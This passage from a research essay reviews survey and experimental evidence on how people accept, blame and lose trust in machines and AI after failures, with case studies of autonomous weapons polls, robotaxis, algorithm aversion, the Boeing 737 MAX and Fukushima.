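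More experience of AI does not necessarily make the public more lenient. *Reduced AI Acceptance After the Generative AI Boom* (2025) surveyed people in two waves, asking them to rate on a five-point scale how acceptable it would be for AI to make particular decisions. Acceptance was lower in the second wave. The scale leaves out the error rate, so the results cannot show whether people had become stricter about mistakes or had come to think that AI makes more of them.

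Even with better survey questions, it would be hard to set an acceptable error rate for a software agent that acts on its own. Drivers' crash rates are public, but there are no comparable figures for how often office workers make mistakes such as deleting the wrong file. Respondents asked to accept an agent "as reliable as a person" would each have to guess how reliable a person is.

### Weapons that choose their own targets

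Autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets without further human input once launched, involve both deaths in war and mistakes by machines. Most people object when pollsters describe them in general terms. The political scientist Charli Carpenter found in 2013 that about 55% of American adults opposed them, and later Ipsos surveys found that about 61% of respondents worldwide did.

The political scientist Michael Horowitz thought that these polls gave people too little context. His 2016 experiment found that opposition weakened substantially when respondents read that the weapons would be more useful in battle than the alternatives. Carpenter disputed the study in *How not to measure the public conscience* (2016), a post on the international relations blog Duck of Minerva, and called it "biased in favor of killer robots". Horowitz replied on the same blog in *Building social science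 knowledge on public attitudes and autonomous weapons* (2016) that a question without context mixes opinions about autonomy with opinions about weapons, so it counts someone who dislikes all weapons as an opponent of autonomous ones. Horowitz has a point about the polls, but an experiment that gives people reasons for support can only show that opinion can change, and opponents in a real debate would give reasons too.

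Rosendorf, Smetana and Vranka (2024), in *Algorithmic Aversion?*, gave 999 Americans a scenario in which the United Nations had authorised an operation against insurgents, and a commander had to choose between a remote-controlled drone and an autonomous one. Five versions of the scenario varied the risk that each drone would attack the wrong target, and whether the text named who would be responsible for civilian deaths. A remote-controlled drone also keeps its operator out of danger, so respondents could not favour the autonomous drone because it protected soldiers.

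Respondents were averse to the autonomous drone when it had no advantage in accuracy, but support rose quickly and significantly when the text gave it even a slightly lower risk of error. Error had a stronger influence than the other two factors studied, responsibility and human dignity. Telling people that military leaders would take responsibility made no detectable difference. Some opponents argue that letting a machine decide to kill a person violates human dignity, but the researchers found only limited evidence that this concern lay behind people's opposition.

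*Algorithmic Aversion?* distinguishes objections that better technology could answer, such as that the weapon hits the wrong people, from objections that would remain however good the technology became, such as that killing by machine is undignified. The results suggest that many Americans who reject autonomous weapons hold objections of the first kind. This weakens the argument of campaigners who cite public opposition as grounds for a ban, and it supports the view that people weigh the harm a machine does against what it achieves.

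The finding also holds outside the United States. Rosendorf, Smetana and colleagues ran a similar experiment in the United States, Brazil, Germany and China for *Mind over Metal*. According to Peace Research Center Prague's *Does the public support the usage of autonomous weapons?*, people in all four countries responded similarly to information about targeting risks, and whether the enemy was a terrorist group or an aggressive state made no significant difference. Support was highest in China.

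As in other vignettes about war, respondents took the stated odds as given. None of them first read about an autonomous drone that had already killed the wrong people.

### Refusing a perfectly safe car

Some people say they would reject driverless cars even if the cars were perfectly safe. *Most people still don't want anything to do with robotaxis* (Hawkins, 2026) reports a March 2026 survey of 2,081 American consumers by the Electric Vehicle Intelligence Report, a market research group. In the survey, 53% said they would not ride in a robotaxi. When the pollsters then told them to assume that the technology was "100 percent safe", 42% still said they would never consider using one, and another 22% were not currently considering it.

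Respondents then chose between a perfectly safe robotaxi and a taxi with a human driver. 12% chose the robotaxi and 56% chose the human driver. A $5 discount raised the robotaxi's share to 19%. About a third said they would prefer a human driver even if robotaxis were both safe and cheaper.

These figures are hard to explain with a simple threshold for acceptable accident rates, because no rate can be lower than zero. But the 42% probably overstates how many people refuse on principle. On every question in the poll, at least a third of respondents said that they did not use taxis or ride-hailing services and had no plans to. Someone who always drives to work has no use for a robotaxi, however safe. Others may have been unable to imagine a perfectly safe car and judged the ones they had read about instead. People who would never ride in a robotaxi may also not mind if others do.

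The last point may explain much of the difference from the weapons experiments, where a small gain in accuracy changed many minds. The drone respondents judged what a commander should do, at no risk to themselves, while the robotaxi respondents chose how they would travel. People can refuse a ride for reasons unrelated to harm, such as liking to talk to the driver or wanting to protect the driver's job. A survey asking whether a city should allow perfectly safe robotaxis would better test public tolerance.

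### Whether the answers predict behaviour

Some of the reluctance people express about machines also shows in their behavior. In an experiment by Longoni and colleagues, cited in *Public Perceptions of AI in Medicine and Implications for Future Medical Education*, 40% of people enrolled for a free diagnosis when a human would make it, compared with 26% when an equally accurate computer would.

Stated thresholds are less useful for predicting how many people will use a product. In the March 2026 poll, only 5% said they would use a robotaxi right away. But 5% of American adults is more than 12 million people, and Waymo was providing nearly half a million paid rides a week in early 2026, according to Kothari's *Americans Are Warming Up To Robotaxis*. A company can therefore have enough riders even if most people would not use its cars. In February 2026, Pew Research Center found that 71% of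 Americans would be uncomfortable riding in a driverless car, and that people who had ridden in one were more comfortable than those who had not. Riding may have made some of them more comfortable, but others may have tried it because they were already comfortable.

*Implementing artificial intelligence in breast cancer screening*, a study of Australian women's views, notes that its participants were unlikely to face the choice in practice, so their answers may not reflect their real preferences. Shariff and colleagues add that norms can change quickly, and that passengers often go from nervous to relaxed, or even too trusting, once they are riding in a self-driving car.

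Thresholds are probably even less useful for predicting how the public will react to an accident. Survey respondents are given an error rate, while people who read about a crash see a named victim and perhaps a video, and must guess from that whether the rate is too high. Thresholds can also change, as answers about acceptable deaths did during the Iraq War. To learn whether a crash makes people stricter or more forgiving, researchers would have to ask the same people for their threshold before and after it.

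## How people assign blame after a machine fails

Acceptance thresholds measure what people say they would tolerate when nothing has yet gone wrong. Other experiments show people a particular failure and measure how much confidence they lose, whom they blame and how far their distrust spreads. Blame is a judgment that someone or something is at fault for a harm, which is different from wanting a machine to stop operating. But if one visible mistake can destroy the confidence built by a good record, expecting success will not keep people tolerant of a technology for long.

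### Losing confidence after seeing a mistake

The best-known evidence comes from *Algorithm Aversion* (Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey, 2015), whose title is now the usual name for people's reluctance to rely on algorithms that outperform humans. In the first of its five studies, 361 people in a university laboratory played admissions officers and used past business students' application data to forecast how each student had ranked in their class. A statistical model made the same forecasts from the same data.

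The researchers randomly divided participants into four groups. One group saw 15 of the model's forecasts with the true results, another made 15 forecasts and learned how accurate they were, a third did both, and the fourth did neither. Everyone then chose whether the model's forecasts or their own would determine a bonus of up to $10.

The model's forecasts were off by about 23 percentile points on average, and people's by about 27. In a second task, ranking American states by their number of departing airline passengers, people's errors were nearly twice as large as the model's. Yet participants who had seen the model make forecasts were less likely to bet on it. Across the five studies, 741 participants saw the results of both the model and the human forecaster, and 83% of them saw the model do better. Even these participants chose the model less often than those who had never seen it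 make a forecast, although in one study the difference could have been due to chance. The published test statistics imply a correlation of about 0.38 between seeing both forecasters and rejecting the model in the first study. The implied correlation is 0.12 to 0.23 in the three later studies that had a comparison group.

Participants also rated their confidence in each forecaster from 1 to 5. The table compares people who had seen neither forecaster with people who had seen only the one they were rating:

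| Task and choice | Participants | Confidence in the model: unseen, seen | Confidence in the human: unseen, seen |
|---|---|---|---|
| Students; the model or oneself | 361 | 3.04, 2.49 | 2.70, 2.47 |
| Airline passengers; the model or oneself | 410 | 3.40, 3.34 | 2.85, 2.90 |
| Airline passengers, larger repeat | 1,036 | 3.75, 3.34 | 2.92, 2.78 |
| Students; the model or another person | 354 | 3.30, 2.86 | 3.11, 2.79 |

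In every study, people who had not seen the model or the human at work trusted the model more, so they did not start out averse to algorithms. Logg, Minson and Moore (2019) also found, in *Algorithm appreciation*, that people often prefer algorithmic judgment to human judgment. People may expect a great deal of a machine and then be disappointed when they watch it work.

Some of that disappointment was reasonable. A model that misses by 23 percentile points is not very good, and participants could not have known this beforehand. Their mistake was to switch to a worse forecaster. It cost the average participant in the first study about 40 cents, and nobody was harmed. These results show how people choose a tool for themselves, and may not describe how they judge a machine that has injured a stranger.

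### When the effect weakens

The last row of the table suggests that people may be more lenient towards themselves than towards humans in general. In that study the human forecaster was a stranger, and it was the only study in which confidence in the human fell significantly after participants saw the forecasts. Confidence in the model still fell slightly more.

In *People Avoid Algorithms (and Other People) After Seeing Them Make Blatant Mistakes*, Müller-Trede, Sajons and Shvartsman report four experiments on blatant mistakes, which even people with little expertise confidently recognise. These mistakes put participants off more than equally large errors that were harder to spot, whether the machine was a forecasting model or a large language model. In the two experiments that compared algorithms with people, participants avoided both similarly after a blatant mistake. If these findings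 apply to driverless cars, a car loses public confidence mainly by doing something that any driver can see is wrong, as Koopman argued about the Cruise collision, and its overall error rate matters less.

People also forgive algorithms that they can correct. In three studies where participants could earn money for accurate forecasts, *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion* (Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey, 2016) found that people would use an imperfect algorithm if they could modify it even slightly. This is encouraging for office software, whose users can edit its output, but it is little help to a robotaxi company, since neither the passenger nor the pedestrian can adjust the car.

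Aversion to AI also depends on the task. *AI Aversion or Appreciation?*, a meta-analysis, found that people prefer AI when they think it is more capable than humans and that the decision doesn't need to be tailored to an individual. Otherwise they prefer humans, by about half a standard deviation. A meta-analysis by Li found that reluctance to accept AI is small and decreasing. Both meta-analyses combine many kinds of attitude and behaviour, so neither tests whether people have become more forgiving after a failure.

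### Who gets the blame

When a machine harms someone, its makers, owners and users may all share the blame. In *Judging Autonomous Vehicles*, Rachlinski and Wistrich (2022) tested how judges divide it by surveying 967 trial judges, nearly all American, at judicial education conferences where more than nine in ten attendees took part. In the first experiment, 531 judges read about a taxi that hit a pedestrian who was jaywalking and glancing at a phone. Glare from a mirrored building had confused either a human driver or the sensors of a self-driving car. The judges also read that the two kinds of car had similar accident rates.

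Judges assigned the taxi 52% of the fault when it drove itself and 43% when a human drove it, a difference of about a third of a standard deviation. This difference could decide a real case, because in these states a pedestrian who is mostly at fault recovers nothing. In the self-driving version, 67% of judges assigned the taxi at least half the fault, which would allow the pedestrian to recover something, compared with 51% in the human-driven version.

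In Minnesota and Texas the human driver also had a name, which the researchers chose to suggest a white man, a white woman or a black man:

| Driver | Average share of fault | Judges assigning the driver at least half |
|---|---|---|
| Self-driving car | 52% | 67% |
| Bonnie | 47% | 60% |
| DeShawn | 43% | 49% |
| Brad | 39% | 43% |

The judges did not treat the car significantly worse than Bonnie, so prejudice against machines may be no larger than prejudice against women drivers.

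In the second experiment, 436 other judges were asked to set damages for pain and suffering. The taxi company had already accepted full liability, and the injuries were identical in both versions. The average award was $330,000 when the taxi drove itself and $256,000 when a human drove, but the median was $100,000 in both. The awards differed at the extremes, with 13% of judges awarding nothing when a human drove, compared with 6% when the taxi drove itself. More than a fifth of the judges gave no answer, many because they wanted more information.

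The result on fault has a defensible explanation. A human driver can cause a crash through a moment's inattention, while an automated car's failure may reflect poor testing by a whole team of engineers. That reasoning cannot justify a larger payment for the same injury. Rachlinski and Wistrich suggest that the judges may have used compensation to punish the company, or may have imagined a faster impact because they assumed a machine would not brake at the last moment.

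A driverless car can attract blame even when another driver caused the crash. In three experiments with nearly 2,700 people, Julian De Freitas and colleagues found that participants held the maker of a blameless driverless car more liable than they held a blameless human driver or the maker of an ordinary car. The driverless car drew their attention, so they imagined what it might have done differently. Waymo's cars are seldom at fault in their serious crashes, so if the experiments are a good guide, a company like Waymo will face blame for many crashes that a better car could not have prevented.

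The pattern changes when a person and a machine share control. Awad and colleagues (2020) asked people about cases in which a car with one human driver and one machine driver killed a pedestrian. When only one driver had made a mistake, people blamed that driver more, whether human or machine. When both had, they blamed the machine less. Rachlinski and Wistrich think this is compatible with their own findings. People expect automated systems to be better than humans, so they fault both a person who fails to use one properly and a machine that hits a careless pedestrian.

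McManus, Mesick and Rutchick (2025) compared harm done by human drivers and soldiers with the same harm done by autonomous cars and robot soldiers. People blamed those who had acted themselves more than those who had handed the task to a machine. The smaller the human's part in the harm, the more people blamed the manufacturer and its executives. *Human Perceptions of AI-Caused Harm* (2025) similarly found that laypeople expect both users and developers to pay damages, with developers paying the largest share in most cases.

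### The moral crumple zone

A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. *Moral Crumple Zones* (Elish, 2019) applies the term to a person who has little control over an automated system but takes the blame when it fails. That person's reputation suffers, while the technology and the company behind it receive little blame.

One of Elish's main cases is the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania in 1979. The operators made it worse by shutting off pumps that were sending cooling water to the reactor. But no instrument showed them directly how much cooling water there was, and the tank they had to infer it from stayed full. Managers had also ignored recurring trouble with clogged filters. Newspapers still focused on human error. The presidential commission described systemic problems at length, but it too wrote that the equipment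 was good enough to have kept the accident minor "except for human failures".

Elish saw the same danger for the safety driver of the Uber test car that killed a pedestrian in 2018. The driver had been looking away from the road, but Uber had cut each car's crew from two people to one and had no formal safety plan (Macrae, 2022, *Learning from the Failure of Autonomous and Intelligent Systems*).

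Elish's argument rests on a few selected accidents and the press coverage of them, so it cannot show how common the pattern is. The experiment by Awad and colleagues gives it some support, since participants put little blame on the machine when a human had also erred. But people do not always place all the blame on the nearest human. In an experiment that Rachlinski and Wistrich describe, participants read about a crash resembling Uber's, and a bare majority thought the distracted driver should bear full legal responsibility.

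When a company removes the driver from a taxi, it also removes a person who could take the blame for the car's mistakes. The company is then the only one left to blame, unless another road user was involved. An employee who has to approve a software agent's actions is much more exposed to blame, particularly if the agent works too fast for anyone to check it properly.

### Judging people by intention and machines by results

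In *How Humans Judge Machines* (2021), Hidalgo, Orghian and colleagues offer a general explanation for these differences. They recruited 5,904 Americans online and gave them short stories in which either a person or a machine did the same thing. Between 150 and 200 people judged each version. The researchers concluded that people judge humans by their intentions and machines by their outcomes.

They reached this conclusion with a model that predicts how wrong an action seems from how harmful and how intentional it seems, with all three on scales from 0 to 1. The estimates, leaving out the constants, were:

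machine: wrongness = 0.35 × harm − 0.17 × intention + 0.30 × harm × intention

human: wrongness = 0.18 × harm − 0.16 × intention + 0.51 × harm × intention

When an action is wholly unintentional, going from no harm to extreme harm adds 0.35 to its judged wrongness if a machine did it, but only 0.18 if a human did. When the action is fully intentional, the same change adds 0.65 for the machine and 0.70 for the human. People therefore excuse accidents by humans much more readily than accidents by machines, but the difference nearly disappears when the harm looks deliberate. For example, participants judged a driverless car more harshly than a human driver in stories where a pedestrian ran in front of the car or the car swerved to avoid a falling tree.

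The slogan about intentions and outcomes overstates the findings, however. Intention by itself explained no more than 2% of the variation in judgments of either humans or machines, while harm by itself explained over 40% in both cases, so outcomes matter a great deal in judging people too. Hidalgo and colleagues' model also assumes that the actor's identity doesn't affect how harmful or intentional an action seems. They call this assumption "heroic" because identity does affect both ratings.

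*Why people judge humans differently from machines* (2022) describes an experiment by Malle and colleagues in which people expected a robot, more than a human, to divert a runaway trolley so that it killed one person instead of four. When Hidalgo and colleagues repeated the experiment with 200 people, the difference was small and not statistically significant.

### Whether success earns a machine credit

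If people judge machines by results, a good result should improve their view of a machine more than their view of a person. Success would then matter even more for AI than it does in war, which would strengthen the case for applying the wartime thesis to AI. Hidalgo and colleagues' stories allow a rough test of this prediction.

In one set of scenarios, a tsunami threatens a town of 10,000 people. Either a politician or an algorithm must choose between saving half the town for certain and trying to evacuate everyone, with an even chance of success. Participants rated the politician much more favourably than the algorithm after a failed gamble and after a successful one in which everyone lived. After a success, they were also more willing to hire or promote the politician. The two received nearly equal ratings only when they took the safe option. Versions with a forest fire and a hurricane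 gave similar results.

So success did not make up the difference. Participants saw the politician's successful gamble as more intentional than the algorithm's, and people seem to give credit for good intentions as well as good results. In stories about hiring and university admissions, humans also received more credit than algorithms for correcting a bias. By contrast, in an experiment by Hong and colleagues, which Rachlinski and Wistrich summarise, participants praised an autonomous car more than a human driver for getting a sick passenger to hospital, and blamed the two equally for a fatal crash. This one experiment does not outweigh the other results, but it shows that how people assign credit depends on the story.

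People also judge machines less harshly than humans for discrimination. In eight studies of sex discrimination in hiring, Bigman and colleagues (2023) found that people were less outraged when an algorithm discriminated than when a person did, and less likely to hold the company responsible. The researchers attributed the difference to motive, since people seldom think of an algorithm as prejudiced. A company's reputation also improved less when its algorithm reduced inequality than when its employees did.

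These experiments test reactions to single actions rather than to the expected success of a whole undertaking. None of them showed participants a fleet's safety record over several years and then a fatal crash. The forecasting studies come closest, because participants saw a run of results in which the model usually did better, and they still abandoned it. But Dietvorst and colleagues accept that people would keep using a model with a large enough advantage, as they surely would if it were always right.

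People can also blame a machine less than a person without tolerating it more. In another of Hidalgo and colleagues' stories, either a human cleaner or a robot wiped the bathroom floor with an old national flag. Participants thought the human's action was worse and liked the human less, but they were keener to replace the robot with a person than the person with a robot.

### When one failure discredits other systems

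Distrust can also spread to systems that had no part in a failure, an effect known as spillover. *Algorithmic Transference* (Longoni, Cian and Kyung, 2023) tested this in 13 experiments with about 3,700 people, using examples of AI in government. Participants learned that an algorithm or a human official had made a mistake, then judged a different algorithm or official. They generalized the mistake to the second algorithm more than to the second official. The researchers argue that people see algorithms as more alike than humans, and so treat one algorithm's mistake as evidence about others.

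When one car fails, it is reasonable to infer that others running the same software could fail too. That inference is much weaker for products from different companies, or for a benefits system and a policing system that share only the label "AI". When people make it anyway, a careful company can lose public confidence because of a careless competitor's accident. The experiments measured judgments made soon after people read about a failure, so they do not show how long the effect lasts or whether people learn to tell companies apart as they become familiar with them.

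### Blame as information

Companies and regulators often treat public blame as a nuisance. Killoran and Park (2026), in *Learn from the blame game when AI causes harm*, an opinion article in the journal *PNAS*, argue that they should treat it as evidence about what went wrong. They distinguish three kinds of blame by what people complain about:

| Kind of blame | Typical complaint | What it suggests |
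|---|---|---|
| Ignorance | Nobody can explain how the system works | The system is too opaque |
| Diminished control | The system would not let a person intervene | Too much authority has passed from people to the machine |
| Condemnation | The system did something that should never happen | The design or use of the system breaks a shared moral rule |

Sorting complaints this way could help companies respond to them. After a crash, a company that hears mostly the second complaint might give passengers or emergency crews a way to stop the car, since publishing more safety statistics would address a concern that few people had raised. But Killoran and Park do not test whether the complaints identify the true cause, and the experiments give some reason to doubt that they do. Rachlinski and Wistrich's judges blamed a self-driving taxi more than a human driver for an accident with the same cause.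 Awad and colleagues' participants blamed a machine less when a human had also made a mistake. In both cases, blame reflected people's assumptions about humans and machines as well as the facts, so it is more useful for deciding whether to investigate than for deciding what caused the accident.

An older objection is that blaming the machine shields the people who built it and chose to use it. Killoran and Park accept part of this. They say that AI systems cannot be morally responsible, because they lack intentions and moral understanding, and that calling a system "autonomous" can become an excuse for its owners. They reply that blame directed at a machine should lead investigators to the designers, companies and regulators behind it.

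How much an algorithm shields a company from blame seems to depend on the harm. Bigman and colleagues found that people held a company less responsible for discrimination if an algorithm had made the decision. But in Hidalgo and colleagues' stories about offensive advertisements, participants assigned the company more of the responsibility when an AI system had designed the advertisement than when a human marketer had. The researchers point out that managers can pass the blame down to a person they delegate to, but lose this protection when they delegate to AI.

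Killoran and Park's main example is a 2023 lawsuit against the American insurer UnitedHealth Group. Families of dead patients allege that the company used an algorithm with a 90% error rate to refuse care that doctors had approved, and relied on fewer than 1% of patients appealing. UnitedHealth denies wrongdoing and says that the software was only a guide and that human reviewers made every decision. That defence would leave its own staff in the moral crumple zone, where people take the blame for a machine's failure.

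## Accidents in aviation, nuclear power and government software

The experiments on blame recorded what people thought within minutes of reading about a failure. Real disasters can show how opinion changes over months and years, but they are harder to interpret. Large accidents are rare, researchers tend to study the famous ones, and nobody can observe how opinion in the same country would have developed without the accident. In *The Normalization of Deviance in AI Development*, Barkett, Kimpton and colleagues (2026) examined the loss of the space shuttle Challenger, the Three Mile Island meltdown and the crashes of the Boeing 737 MAX airliner. They chose these disasters because investigators had documented them thoroughly, and they accept that the cases show how organisations come to fail but not how often.

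### The Boeing 737 MAX

The 737 MAX is a version of an airliner that first won approval in 1967. Boeing fitted larger engines to the old airframe, which changed how the plane handled when its nose pitched steeply upward. Designing a new aircraft would have taken longer and cost more, and airlines would have had to pay for simulator training for their pilots. Boeing instead corrected the handling with software, the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS). The software was far simpler than modern AI, but it could act without a command from the pilots. It worked, and failed, as follows:

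1. A sensor on the side of the nose measured the angle of attack, which is the angle at which the wings meet the oncoming air.
2. When that angle looked dangerously steep, MCAS pushed the nose down.
3. On both fatal flights the sensor gave false readings, so MCAS pushed the nose down when there was no need.
4. The pilots forced the nose back up, and MCAS pushed it down again, until the plane crashed.

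Barkett and colleagues describe how MCAS began as a minor system for rare situations. During development Boeing gave it more power over the plane and let it rely on a single sensor, judging each change acceptable at the time. The House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure's *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020) found that pilots did not know about MCAS, and blamed both Boeing's secrecy and weak oversight by the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA). Democratic staff wrote that report, but the engineering faults are not in dispute. The FAA's own review listed the single sensor first among its safety problems, according to a document published by the Senate Commerce Committee.

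The first crash, of Lion Air flight 610 in Indonesia on 29 October 2018, killed all 189 people on board. The FAA sent airlines an emergency directive but still permitted the plane to fly. On 10 March 2019 Ethiopian Airlines flight 302 crashed in very similar circumstances, killing 157. Regulators around the world grounded the MAX within days, and the FAA followed on 13 March (Fortune, 2019). One crash could have been bad luck or a pilot's mistake, but a second similar crash less than five months later pointed to the design.

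The FAA lifted its order grounding the Boeing 737 Max on 18 November 2020, after 20 months. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Boeing 737 Max to Fly Again, Clouded by Certification Concerns* (2020), airlines had to correct the flaws in MCAS and train pilots, partly in simulators, to handle its failures before flying the plane again.

### What passengers said and what they did

While the plane was out of service, most people told pollsters they would avoid it. In May 2019 the bank Barclays surveyed 1,756 people in Europe and North America who flew at least once a year. Only 19% said they would be comfortable boarding a MAX as soon as it returned, while 43% would wait months or longer and 21% expected never to be comfortable (Creedy, 2019, *Survey finds 1 in 5 will never be comfortable flying the MAX*). In December 2020, Ipsos (2020) told 1,005 Americans about the crashes and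 the plane involved, then asked whether they would fly on one. 26% thought they were likely to right away, and 37% thought they were likely to once it had been flying again for six months.

American Airlines resumed MAX flights on 29 December 2020, between Miami and New York. It told passengers which plane they would be on and let them switch at no cost. Skift (2021) reported that 13 of its 14 MAX flights in the first week were more than 90% full. The airline had filled an average of only 65% of its seats in the first nine months of 2020. However, it was a holiday week, and aviation enthusiasts and officials took some of the seats on the first day, so these figures overstate demand for the plane. The Brazilian airline Gol, which had resumed MAX flights earlier in December, filled 81% of its seats that month, one percentage point less than a year before. The Independent pointed out that this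 figure also covered older 737s.

Arnold Barnett, a statistician at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), had predicted this outcome ten months earlier in INFORMS's *When Boeing's 737 MAX Returns to the Skies* (2020). After staff dragged a bleeding passenger off a United Airlines flight in 2017, 79% of people who knew of the incident told pollsters they would choose American Airlines over United, other things being equal, but the actual boycott was too small to detect. Passengers had also returned to an earlier airliner, the DC-10, after crashes. The FAA grounded it for 37 days after a 1979 crash in Chicago killed everyone on board, and within six months traffic data showed no sign that Americans were avoiding it. When another DC-10 crashed in Iowa in 1989, bookings fell sharply but recovered by the end of the year.

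Barnett also gave examples in which demand fell. Southwest Airlines estimated that it lost $100 million in revenue after an engine explosion killed one passenger in 2018, and American air traffic was still 9% lower a year after the attacks of 11 September 2001. He thought the difference was that travellers in those cases could reasonably fear a repeat at any moment, while the MAX would return only after experts from around the world had agreed that the problem was solved.

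*A Statistical Analysis of the Potential Impact of Boeing 737 MAX Crashes* (Zhang, 2020), a thesis that Barnett supervised, tried to measure in advance whether passengers would avoid the MAX. Zhang counted the occupied seats on airline seat maps for flights before and after the plane's planned return, on one American Airlines route and one Air Canada route, and found no statistically significant avoidance. The test could have missed a modest boycott, because few people were booking flights during the pandemic and some of those who did had not yet chosen a seat.

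Polls and bookings differed partly because of what people knew. Six months after the MAX returned, *The 737 Max Is Back* (Russell and Unnikrishnan, 2021) reported that most passengers did not know they were on one, and that those who did know seemed not to care. The passengers who did not know had not decided to tolerate the plane's record. In a May 2019 Reuters poll about choosing flights, described in *Fears of flying Boeing's 737 MAX won't get in way* (Kahn and Rucinski, 2019), price came first and only 3% gave priority to the maker or model of the aircraft.

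Passengers who did know were not accepting the old risk either, since Boeing had changed the plane. Their return is therefore weak evidence about the wartime thesis, which concerns deaths that continue while people wait for success. It fits the idea that people forgive a technology once they believe someone competent has found and fixed the fault. But it does not establish that the repair brought them back, because no unrepaired MAX returned to service for comparison.

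### Whether flying's record protected it

Distrust of the MAX seems to have spread little to flying in general. One reason is that nervous passengers could avoid the MAX and still fly. When it was grounded, United had to replace or rebook only 40 of its 4,800 daily flights. Travellers can also tell one aircraft from another if they look, whereas participants in the spillover experiments readily blamed one algorithm for another's mistake.

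The best polling evidence comes from January 2024, when a panel blew off an Alaska Airlines MAX 9 at 16,000 feet. Soon afterwards, about seven in ten Americans still called planes a very or somewhat safe way to travel, according to a poll reported by the news agency AP. Only two in ten had a great deal of confidence that airlines maintained planes properly. AVweb's *Booking Tool Allows Passengers To Opt Out Of Boeing 737 MAX Aircraft* reports that searches excluding the MAX 9 on the travel site Kayak rose 15-fold, but there may still have been few of them if very few people had excluded it before.

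These figures are consistent with the idea that decades of safe flying protected the industry, but they do not prove it, since people who need to fly may call it safe for that reason alone. Aviation's safety record also depends on how the industry handles accidents. *Robots Are Already Killing People* (Schneier and Ottenheimer, 2023) traces American air regulation to deaths in the industry's first decades and notes that experts now examine every airline crash closely. A new technology lacks both a long safety record and experienced accident investigators.

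The same record had helped to cause the crashes. Boeing employees carried out much of the safety analysis that the FAA was supposed to oversee, and after decades of mostly successful cooperation, trust had replaced independent checking. When FAA engineers raised concerns, their managers overruled them. Barkett and colleagues call one part of this pattern "false assurance from prior success", meaning that an organisation takes the absence of disaster as evidence of safety. Before the Challenger disaster, NASA engineers had seen damage to the seals in the booster rockets, but each safe flight made the next launch easier to approve.

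Barkett and colleagues think AI companies are repeating the mistake, because each release that ends without catastrophe makes it harder to argue for stricter standards. They concede that the public evidence, such as companies' revisions of their safety policies, would look much the same if the companies were learning from experience. They also point out that AI researchers discuss these dangers far more openly than NASA or Boeing did.

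### Fukushima and nuclear power

On 11 March 2011 an earthquake and tsunami cut the backup power at the Fukushima Daiichi nuclear plant in Japan. Several reactors melted down, and more than 150,000 people had to leave their homes. Two Swiss researchers had surveyed opinion on nuclear power a few months earlier, so they could survey the same people again. This is a better test of changing opinion than most polls, because differences in the results cannot come from sampling different people.

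*Acceptance of nuclear power* (Siegrist and Visschers, 2013) reports a survey of households in German-speaking Switzerland, which were sent questionnaires in autumn 2010, immediately after the Fukushima accident in March 2011, and again that October. Among the 463 people who answered all three, acceptance of nuclear power fell moderately on average, and people's answers before the accident closely predicted their answers afterwards. Their earlier attitudes also strongly influenced how they judged proposals for Switzerland's future energy mix.

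The two researchers also analysed why people accepted nuclear power before and just after the accident. *Risk Perception of Nuclear Energy After Fukushima* (Kristiansen, Bonfadelli and Kovic, 2016) summarises their model, in which trust led people to see nuclear power as more beneficial and less risky, and those two judgments determined whether they accepted it. The accident did not change these relationships. The result supports the first premise of the argument about AI, that people weigh a technology's harm against its benefits.

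In a second panel study, *Why have some people changed their attitudes toward nuclear power*, Siegrist, Sütterlin and Keller (2014) telephoned 561 Swiss residents about 15 months before the Fukushima accident and again about 20 months after it. Some supporters had become opponents, mainly because they now saw less benefit in nuclear power. Respondents also saw somewhat more risk, but that increase did not explain why supporters had switched.

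This is perhaps the closest evidence from an older technology for the wartime thesis. If expected benefits decide how much risk people will accept, an accident does lasting damage more by making the technology seem less worth having than by frightening people. But it is uncertain which came first, the lower perceived benefits or the opposition. Someone who turned against nuclear power for another reason might then have rated its benefits lower, just as Berinsky thought that people predict a war's success because they support it. Switzerland also decided to phase out nuclear power between the two interviews, and the debate may have persuaded people that the country could do without it. Nobody surveyed a similar group of Swiss people who had not heard of Fukushima, so no analysis can separate the effect of the accident from that of the politics that followed.

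A month before the accident, 51.2% of voters in the canton of Berne had backed a new nuclear plant. The change in opinion after the accident lasted: Kristiansen and colleagues surveyed separate samples of 657 to 1,013 people in 2012, 2013 and 2014, and found that opinion became only slightly more favourable over those years. The best predictor of a person's opinion was whether they thought the benefits justified the risks, though that is almost the same question as whether they supported nuclear power.

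### Countries that closed plants and countries that did not

After Fukushima, Belgium, Germany and Switzerland committed themselves to phasing out nuclear power, while Britain and Finland kept it. All five were responding to the same accident, so its size cannot explain the difference. *The Fukushima accident and public perceptions about nuclear power around the globe* (Bauer, Gylstorff and colleagues, 2018) compared opinion in 23 countries, excluding Japan, between 1996 and 2016. Support fell nearly everywhere, but not in Russia, Spain or Latvia. Physical facts such as a country's distance from Fukushima explained little of the variation. A country's reaction to the 1986 Chernobyl accident, the trend in its opinion since 1996 and its long-term acceptance of nuclear power explained more.

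Germany and Finland illustrate this. Bauer and colleagues cite research showing that German news coverage of nuclear power had become mostly sceptical by 1972, so Fukushima confirmed what many Germans already thought. Finns distinguished Japanese technology from their own. With only 23 countries and several possible explanations, the researchers could have found a good fit partly by luck, but their account agrees with the Swiss panel, in which people's earlier attitudes shaped their response.

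Bauer and colleagues also found that people exaggerate how much an accident has changed their minds. In the month after Fukushima, the polling group WIN-Gallup asked 24,556 people in 42 countries what they thought of nuclear power before and after the accident. The shifts respondents reported were larger than those in successive surveys that recorded opinion at the time. A poll that asks people after an AI accident whether they now trust AI less will probably also overstate the loss of trust.

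Support for nuclear power fell most in the places that accidents hit hardest. After the Fukushima accident, support and trust collapsed in Japan, while British attitudes hardly changed. Nakayachi and colleagues asked Japanese people how anxious they were about 51 hazards, and a nuclear accident rose from 19th place in 2008 to second in 2012, according to the review *Risk Perception and Anxiety Regarding Radiation*. After Chernobyl, European attitudes also hardened most in the places that received the most fallout. *Beliefs, Attitudes, and Intentions toward Nuclear Energy before and after Chernobyl* found that Dutch people had become more hostile to nuclear energy a month after the accident and less so five months later. Bauer and colleagues report that support across Europe only partly recovered from Chernobyl.

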